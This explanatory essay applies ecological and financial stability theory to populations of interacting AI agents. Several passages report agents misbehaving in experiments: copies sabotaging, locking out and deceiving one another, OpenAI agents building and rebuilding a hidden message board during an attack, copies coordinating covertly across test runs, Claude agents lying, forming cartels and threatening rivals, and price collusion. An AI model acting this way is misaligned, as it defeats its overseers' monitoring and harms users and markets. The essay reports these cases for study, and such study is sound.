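| Strong random noise added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% |
| Limit on agents' trading during heavy selling | −35% |
| Different settings for the agents' risk rules | −52% |
| Spread trades, limited trading and different settings together | −63% |

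The noise made agents' views more independent, but it also made the agents trade far more. The best single remedy in the table varied how agents reacted to the market without changing their views. It worked for rules that reduce holdings when prices become volatile but had no clear effect on rules triggered by a client's losses, for which spreading out trades helped more. None of the remedies that reduced sell-offs measurably hurt clients.

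The result on concentration is a good reason not to blame monoculture for every crash, but it depends on what the agents have views about. If a popular model advised all its clients to leave the stock market, that model's market share would matter, as it did for the false signal. The model behind this result also leaves out how language models react and traders who might anticipate the agents. But *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, which did use language models, also found failures across model families rather than in just one model.

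### When differences make a network more stable

Differences between agents can also change how a disturbance spreads between them. In *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems*, Duthie gave the members of random systems different response speeds, multiplying each member's row of the community matrix by its speed. The speeds were spread evenly between 0 and 2. Duthie generated a million systems of each size, with every possible link present and σ = 0.4, and compared each with a version in which all members had the same speed.

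| Members | Stable with equal speeds | Stable with varied speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 960,711 | 960,217 |
| 10 | 615,976 | 615,069 |
| 20 | 7,399 | 16,493 |
| 25 | 36 | 383 |

Varying the speeds more than doubled the number of stable systems with 20 members, but over 98% were still unstable. It also destabilised 3,493 of the 7,399 systems that were stable at equal speeds, so an operator whose agents are already stable would take a large risk by varying their speeds at random. Choosing the speeds deliberately works better. For some system sizes, a computer search produced stability up to 10,000 times as often as equal speeds did. Adjusting speeds could be practical for agents, since 20 agents have only 20 speeds but 380 possible links.

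However, different speeds can't stop agents from drifting together. At the point where a shared drift neither grows nor fades, the forces on every agent balance, so how quickly each one responds doesn't matter. Speeds matter only for instabilities that involve oscillation. In Duthie's simulations, different speeds never changed whether a network of mutualists was stable. The same should be true of agents that endorse one another's claims.

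Montanari, Zanin and Motter (2026), in *Disorder-promoted stability*, studied more generally when differences between members make a system more stable. If one number describes each member's state, each link is equally strong in both directions and all members have equivalent positions in the network, a system of identical members is at least as stable as one whose members differ. For example, two agents that help each other with strength 0.9 and have self-regulation 1 have a leading eigenvalue of −0.1. Changing their self-regulation to 1.3 and 0.7 keeps the average the same but raises the eigenvalue to −0.05, so they recover more slowly from a disturbance.

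This can change when each member has two changing quantities, such as a position and a speed. An agent that reacts to both a price and its recent trend might be an example. In simulated networks of this kind with one-way links, about a quarter of small random changes to the members' damping, which slows their movement, made the network more stable. The rest made it less stable or had no effect, and Montanari and colleagues warn against assuming that any variety is stabilising.

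They also report that disorder strongly stabilised mostly mutualistic Lotka-Volterra communities and tended to destabilise competitive ones. The starting point here was a set of species that didn't interact at all, so this need not contradict the earlier result that mutualism is destabilising. In this model, a species' self-regulation also rises with its abundance. Suppose two species would settle at abundances of 1 and 0.2 alone, so the slower one recovers at a rate of 0.2. If they help each other with strength 0.3, they settle at about 1.16 and 0.55, and the slowest recovery rate rises to 0.47. Agents whose self-regulation stays fixed, for instance because they recheck their sources equally often whatever the others do, would not get this benefit from helping one another.

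## How far does the comparison between species and AI agents hold?

After the financial crisis that began in 2007, May and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England applied May's ecological theory to banks, which lend to one another and can cause one another to fail. Banks resemble AI agents more closely than species do, because both choose their partners and can change their behaviour quickly. The debate that followed shows which parts of the theory still hold outside ecology.

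### Banks as an ecosystem

Haldane and May suggested in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011) that financial markets could become unstable by growing too complex, as May's random communities do. But in their model of banks, extra links could also protect against failure. Suppose a bank has assets worth 1, capital of 0.05 and debts of 0.3 to other banks of the same kind. A shock that costs it 0.35 uses up its capital and passes the remaining 0.3 on to its creditors. If five creditors share that loss equally, each loses 0.06, more than its capital, and fails too. If ten share it, each loses 0.03 and survives.

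Financial trouble can also spread between banks in ways that having more creditors doesn't dilute. A failing bank may sell its assets in a hurry, which lowers their price for every bank that holds them, and the effect grows as more banks fail. Banks that fear losses may stop lending, which forces others to stop too.

Haldane and May also warned that when banks all spread their money in the same way, each becomes safer but they are more likely to fail together. Suppose three banks each hold a different asset, and each asset has a 1% chance of collapsing. Each bank then has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that all three fail together is one in a million. If each bank instead holds a third of every asset, Haldane and May's formula puts each bank's chance of failing at 4.5 in a million, but if one fails, all three do. They recommended larger capital reserves for the biggest and best-connected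 banks, more variety between banks, and separating risky trading from other banking.

The physicist Neil Johnson replied in the same issue of *Nature* with *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*. A paper plane can help explain flight, but it can't carry passengers. Johnson argued that a small change in what counts as a link can turn a stable model into an unstable one, and that in markets both the institutions and their links can change as fast as the disturbance. Anyone who recommends policy from such a model should therefore test it against financial data first.

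The creditor example supports this objection, because more links help if losses spread through loans but not if they spread through prices. The economist Thomas Lux, whose comment appeared beside Johnson's, was more favourable. Regulators had studied banks one at a time, and Lux thought results about networks from other sciences could help them see the whole system. But Lux also wanted data on how banks are linked and how they choose their partners.

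### Loops between banks

In *Pathways towards instability in financial networks*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2016) came closer to what Johnson had asked for by using real balance sheets. They divided each loan between banks by the lender's capital. If a bank with capital of 10 has lent 8 to another, the ratio is 0.8. When a borrower weakens, the lender marks down its loan. This weakens the lender, so its creditors mark down their loans too. If the largest eigenvalue of the table of these ratios is below 1, losses fade as they spread. If it is above 1, losses can grow, depending on how sharply a bank's chance of default rises with its losses.

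Losses can grow only if the loans form loops. Suppose three banks lend to one another in a ring, with every ratio at 0.8. Even in the worst case, each trip around the ring shrinks a loss to 0.8³, or about 0.51, of its previous size. But if one of these banks also belongs to a second, identical ring, its loss can come back 1.02 times as large through the two rings combined. This can happen even though no bank has lent another more than its own capital, and the average bank has lent the others only 0.96 times its capital in total.

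The researchers then took the 2013 balance sheets of 50 large European banks and arranged the loans between them so that they formed no loops. They added loans at random, one at a time, and adjusted the sizes of the others to keep each bank's total lending and borrowing the same. In 100 repetitions, the eigenvalue could pass 1 with as few as 3% of the possible loans in place, or about 74 of 2,450. Some networks crossed the threshold several times before ending up unstable, because a new loan outside any loop reduces the size of the loans inside one.

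Spreading the same total interaction strength over more links can stabilise a random community, but it didn't protect these banks, because losses push every lender in the same direction. Adding banks could also destabilise the network, even if lending per bank stayed the same. This happened in small networks where the average bank had lent more than its capital and only the arrangement of loans kept the network stable. As a random network grows, the eigenvalue approaches the average ratio of lending to capital, so a stabilising arrangement becomes less likely.

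Loans between banks are mostly confidential, so Bardoscia and colleagues inferred them from each bank's totals. Their result shows that real balance sheets permit this instability, but not how close the actual network was to it. Regulators limit how much a bank can lend to any single borrower, and the result suggests that a bank that complies by lending to more borrowers may create new loops. An operator who forbids agents to rely heavily on any one other agent could also create loops if each agent then consults more of them.

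### Price jumps too fast for people

Trading programs resemble AI agents even more closely. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Neil Johnson and colleagues searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. They found 18,520 cases in which a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. The distribution of jump sizes changed for crashes shorter than about 0.65 seconds and for upward spikes shorter than about 0.95 seconds. People can hardly react that quickly, so the researchers concluded that programs alone determine prices at these speeds.

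Their explanation is that traders crowd into the same strategies. In their model, each trader follows strategies based on the last *m* price movements, and there are 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. A program that has to act very fast can consider only a few past movements, so it has few strategies to choose from. Once there are more traders than strategies, many traders buy or sell together without intending to.

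| Traders | Typical price fluctuation, 16 strategies | Typical price fluctuation, 8,192 strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | at least 14 | 10 |
| 200 | at least 29 | 14 |

Doubling the number of traders doubles the fluctuations when there are few strategies, but raises them by only about 40% when there are many, because independent trades partly cancel, as random links do in May's formula. Some newcomers would even stabilise the market. In this model, adding traders whose strategies oppose the popular ones reduces the jumps to about a tenth of their size.

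Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, dispute that explanation. Using almost the same definition, they found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, in 100 heavily traded American stocks each year. A third of the 2021 jumps came on one day, when traders who had bet against certain stocks rushed to buy them back. The gap between buying and selling prices usually widened before a jump, a sign that few orders were waiting, and the largest price changes tended to follow small trading volumes. A person or a program can widen this gap by cancelling orders. The pattern was similar in 2007–2008, when people still did more of the trading, so Henrichs and colleagues think the mix of traders matters little.

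A shortage of orders could itself result from many programs withdrawing at once, which would be a form of crowding. Neither team knew who had placed which order, so we don't know whether this happened. Johnson and colleagues showed that their model is consistent with the jumps, but a simpler explanation fits many of the same facts. A sudden collective failure among AI agents will be hard to explain for the same reason unless there is a record of which agent responded to which.

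### Six assumptions

In one respect, May's model of random communities describes newly assembled agents better than it describes species, because almost nothing has yet removed the agents that don't fit in. Haldane and May pointed out that financial systems have also had much less time than ecosystems for this kind of selection, and that governments protect some banks from it.

Other assumptions fit agents less well. In the table, an optimistic error makes a population look more stable than it is, and a pessimistic error does the opposite.

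| Assumption behind May's limit | How agents fit, compared with species | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an equilibrium | Similar in repetitive work, worse in projects that end | Overlooks jumps to another equilibrium |
| A few numbers describe each member | Worse | Mostly optimistic |
| Links stay fixed while the system responds | Worse | Either |
| Effects come in pairs | Worse, except for very small disturbances | Mostly optimistic |
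| Members can't redesign the network | Worse | Mostly optimistic |
| No one can alter many members at once | Much worse | Either |

### Whether there is an equilibrium

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested whether a population of agents responds smoothly to incentives. Qian pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and the criteria for judging them before running the experiment. Twenty agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among positions numbered 0 to 15. Position 0 represented what an overseer wanted, and choosing it earned a fixed bonus. A competing reward rose towards a peak at position 12. Agents also earned a little extra for choosing the same position as their neighbours. The theory predicted that the agents' average distance from position 0 would change gradually as either the bonus or the competing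 reward changed.

In all 72 runs, the agents instead gathered at or near one position. When the bonus at position 0 was larger than the peak reward, every agent went to 0 in every run. When the bonus was smaller, most populations settled at or near the peak. When the peak reward was only about 1.3 to 1.5 times the bonus, one or two of the eight runs with the same bonus and peak reward ended differently from the rest.

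We would expect agents that simply compare two payments and take the larger to switch suddenly, so the switch alone isn't evidence of interaction. The exceptional runs are more informative because the agents earned more by staying together, and a few early choices probably decided where the group formed.

In May's theory, each gathering place is an equilibrium. Local stability can describe how a group recovers if one agent leaves, but we can't use it to predict which place the group will choose or how large a change in payments would move it to the other. An operator who saw the agents recover from many small disturbances could therefore be surprised when the whole population moved.

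Qian suggests that interventions on such populations either switch them to another state or do nothing. In one comparison, raising the bonus at position 0 from 6 to 6.5 had no useful effect, while reducing the slope of the competing reward by 0.5 brought all eight populations to position 0. The comparison is uneven because reducing the slope lowered the peak reward from 8.4 to 2.4, which is 12 times the increase in the bonus.

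The theory also assumes that agents stay spread out. In the experiment they never did, so the results don't test the theory and can't refute it. In two earlier attempts with a much smaller model, one population hardly responded to the payments, and the other's response was too weak to distinguish from noise. No population that Qian tested responded smoothly, but only one of the models was capable, and the groups were small.

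May's theory also requires an equilibrium in which every member survives. In another part of the study, three agents bet against one another on the same hidden fact. One saw it correctly, another saw it incorrectly 10% of the time, and the third saw it incorrectly 25% of the time. After 40 rounds, the best-informed agent held at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. The only steady state left the other two with nothing to bet.

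A program has no equilibrium while agents are still writing it. But May's limit could apply to a quantity that should stay steady during that time, such as the number of unresolved conflicts between the agents' changes.

### Describing an agent with a few numbers

Ecologists usually describe a species by its abundance. This leaves out a lot, such as animals' ages and dormant seeds, but it often works. An AI agent's next action can depend on every message it has read, its notes and the files it can open. Even an agent in the two-word naming game could be in any of 1,365 memory states.

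A single number can still be enough to answer a narrow question. In the experiments where agents saw everyone's opinions, the size of the majority predicted most models' choices well. But a single number can be unreliable when an unmeasured factor affects it.

Suppose a pricing agent's price is *x* above its usual level. The agent also keeps notes on how hostile its competitors seem, and these notes are *n* above their usual level. High prices make the notes more hostile, perhaps because competitors respond by undercutting the agent, and hostile notes raise the price:

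rate of change of *x* = −*x* + 0.5*n*

rate of change of *n* = 0.5*x* − 0.1*n*

The agent is unstable even on its own, with a leading eigenvalue of 0.12, but an operator who watched it only briefly would conclude that it regulates itself well. If the operator raises the price by 1 while the notes are normal, the price's deviation from normal shrinks to about a quarter of its initial size within three units of time. However, the notes have changed in the meantime and fade slowly, so the price rises again. After about 15 units of time, it is as far from normal as at the start.

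Hidden memory can also stabilise the system, for instance when an agent remembers a past mistake and avoids it. But an operator who mistakes a quick first recovery for a full one will overestimate *d*, and the system will look safer under May's limit than it is. Tests of recovery should last at least as long as the agents' memories.

### Links that change while the system responds

Johnson warned that links can change as fast as the disturbance, and this applies even more to AI agents than to banks. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions to convert the same program, on a shared machine, each to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for up to four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

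Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents undid one another's work, locked one another out and disguised what they were doing. In terms of the community matrix, each agent's activity harmed the others, and each responded to harm by increasing its own harmful activity.

Yet with Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. The agents recognised that they had incompatible instructions, removed their sabotage and often asked for a person to decide. In several runs they held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers gave up their assignments. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing out the others or did not end. More capable models weren't always gentler, since Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce.

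In the formula for two agents, such a change can determine whether a conflict escalates. If sabotage gives *a* = *b* = −1.5, the leading eigenvalue is 0.5 and the conflict escalates. A truce that reduces both effects to zero lowers the eigenvalue to −1, and the agents return to normal. Someone who measured the links in the first hour would have predicted endless conflict, which for Mythos 5 would almost always have been wrong. The timing of the truce also matters, because at an eigenvalue of 0.5 a deviation grows more than sevenfold in four units of time, leaving the agents with that much more damage to repair.

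Links measured while agents are cooperating can also make the population look more stable than it is, because the agents may start working against one another when their instructions first conflict. Species can change their links too, as when a predator switches to other prey, but unlike agents, two species that compete for food can't agree to stop.

A truce counts as a recovery in May's sense only if the agents' equilibrium was peaceful. The truce also left some users without the work they had asked for, because a program can't be in three languages at once. The experiment forced a conflict on copies of a single model, so we can't use its percentages to estimate how often agents with different owners would make peace.

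### Effects that depend on more than two agents

The community matrix treats the effects of several agents as a sum. Qian tested a case where the sum is completely wrong. One agent sees a coin toss, and another learns only whether the coin matches a hidden fact, which is also heads or tails. Either observation is useless alone, but together they reveal the fact. An agent that received both observations obtained 90% of the information they contain.

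This test showed that a model can combine two clues, but it didn't show that clues combine this way when agents talk among themselves. Anthropic's experiments come closer to testing that. In one, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent each favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time. A fact that would have persuaded a single listener often had little effect once the group favoured the other option.

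Messages can also cancel one another. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so an honest report could contradict a lie and cancel its effect. As that scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing good routes about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' rate fell to 62%.

Joint effects matter little when disturbances are very small. Suppose two agents with deviations *y* and *z* affect a third only through the product 2*yz*. If both deviations are 0.1, the effect is 0.02, which is smaller than either deviation. If both are 1, the effect is 2. May's theory concerns very small disturbances, so joint effects don't invalidate it there, for either agents or species.

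But agents' messages often can't be changed by a very small amount. A supervisor might restart a project only if two workers report the same fault. An operator who altered one worker's report at a time would then find no link from any worker to the supervisor, even though two workers together can trigger a restart. Operators who measure links this way should therefore also change some outputs in pairs, particularly where agents vote or need a second opinion before they act.

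### Agents that add their own links

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) describes agents that made connections their operators hadn't planned. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test set up a hidden message board inside software they shared, and used it while attacking another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI removed the board without realizing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with copies in other test runs.

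A few hidden links per agent can push a system past May's limit. The 100 agents in the earlier example have ten partners each and a radius of 0.95. If each agent gains two partners that the operator doesn't know about, and the new links are as strong as the old ones, the radius rises to 1.04, but the operator would still calculate 0.95.

Anderson doesn't think the OpenAI case shows how strongly agents influence one another. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the other agents may only have encouraged it to do what it was about to do. OpenAI had also switched off its usual monitoring for these tests. The case is better evidence that the number of links between agents can rise without anyone's permission.

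Closing a channel between agents doesn't always remove the link between them. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny because they could read the prices on a public list. An operator would have had to hide the prices as well, which would be possible in few markets.

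Agents can also drop links, as some did in Anthropic's game-building swarms when they stopped touching one another's files. A network diagram from the day of deployment would still include those links, so it could make the population look less stable than it is. Underestimating the number of links is more dangerous, because the operator then has no reason to investigate.

### Changing every copy at once

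A developer can change every copy of a model with one update, which nobody can do to a species. Anderson gives an example of how a change in training can affect the way agents treat each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between agents that run businesses, Claude agents lied, formed cartels and threatened their rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8.

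This power can be very useful to an operator. In the example of the 100 agents, an update that made every agent return to normal twice as fast would raise the largest stable number of partners from about 11 to about 44. Regulators have a weaker version of this power, since they can raise capital requirements for all banks, but ecologists have no comparable power over a forest.

A bad update to a shared model is dangerous because it can shift every copy in the same direction at once. May's theory applies only to small disturbances, and this one is large. It is also the kind of disturbance that fades most slowly when agents reinforce one another.

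Outsiders may have a similar power without changing the model. Anderson points out that many agents in one company read the same codebase or visit the same websites, so misleading content there could affect all of them at once. Diseases and droughts also strike many animals together, but an outsider could time misleading content to do the most harm.

### What an ecology of AI would explain

Some people nevertheless want to understand AI through ecology, for reasons that often have little to do with May's limit. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three indicators of risk from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems, to illustrate a general method whose limitations they also discuss. Unlike a threshold, an indicator can be useful even when nobody knows exactly where failure begins, as long as it rises before failures. Researchers could use past incidents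 to test whether these indicators do.

Others use "ecology" mainly as a description. Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, calls Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the first "agent ecology" to combine large scale with the messiness of the real world. Clark asks what will happen when the agents have money to trade with one another, or pay people to do tasks for them. Either change would add links, but we can't tell whether those links would be stabilising just from calling the system an ecology.

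Two forum essays discuss AI systems that would be more like living species because they would reproduce. *The Next Ecology* predicts that AI models will be copying themselves from server to server by the end of 2027, and that the models best at obtaining computing power will spread. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes hypothetical agents that pay for their own existence and pass better tools and strategies on to their descendants.

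In one discussion, a reader asked what an ecological theory of AI would explain. Another answered that it should predict when artificial species will compete or cooperate over energy and computing power, and explain what causes abrupt changes in their behaviour. The second reader also wanted to know whether limits on the rate of change would give people time to respond.

May's theory could help with part of this, since it gives a condition under which small disturbances grow. The comparison with species would also fit self-copying agents better than today's agents. Their abundance would be the number of copies, and a shortage of computing power would limit them as a shortage of food limits animals. But the theory doesn't cover evolution. It describes whether a fixed set of members returns to equilibrium, while both essays are mostly about how the members would change.

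Many researchers study the risks of interacting agents without ecological models. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use detailed scenarios, because they think such risks depend on the field in which the agents operate. One scenario, about an electricity grid, includes trading agents that all follow the same trend, agents that keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and different kinds of agents whose interaction makes the market chaotic. The first and third of these problems could be instabilities of the kind May studied. But in another scenario, about welfare services, agents gradually come to score citizens without anyone deciding that they should. The scoring could harm people for years while the system remained stable.

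Anderson's main argument, that a group can be unsafe even if each member is safe, is close to May's, and the two pricing agents were a simple example. Anderson also uses an idea from evolution that does not come from May. If operators remove the groups of misbehaving agents they notice, the surviving groups will tend to be the ones that hide well or re-form quickly. Extinctions made some model communities more stable, but removing only easily seen misbehaviour could leave a population that looks stable because the rest is hidden.
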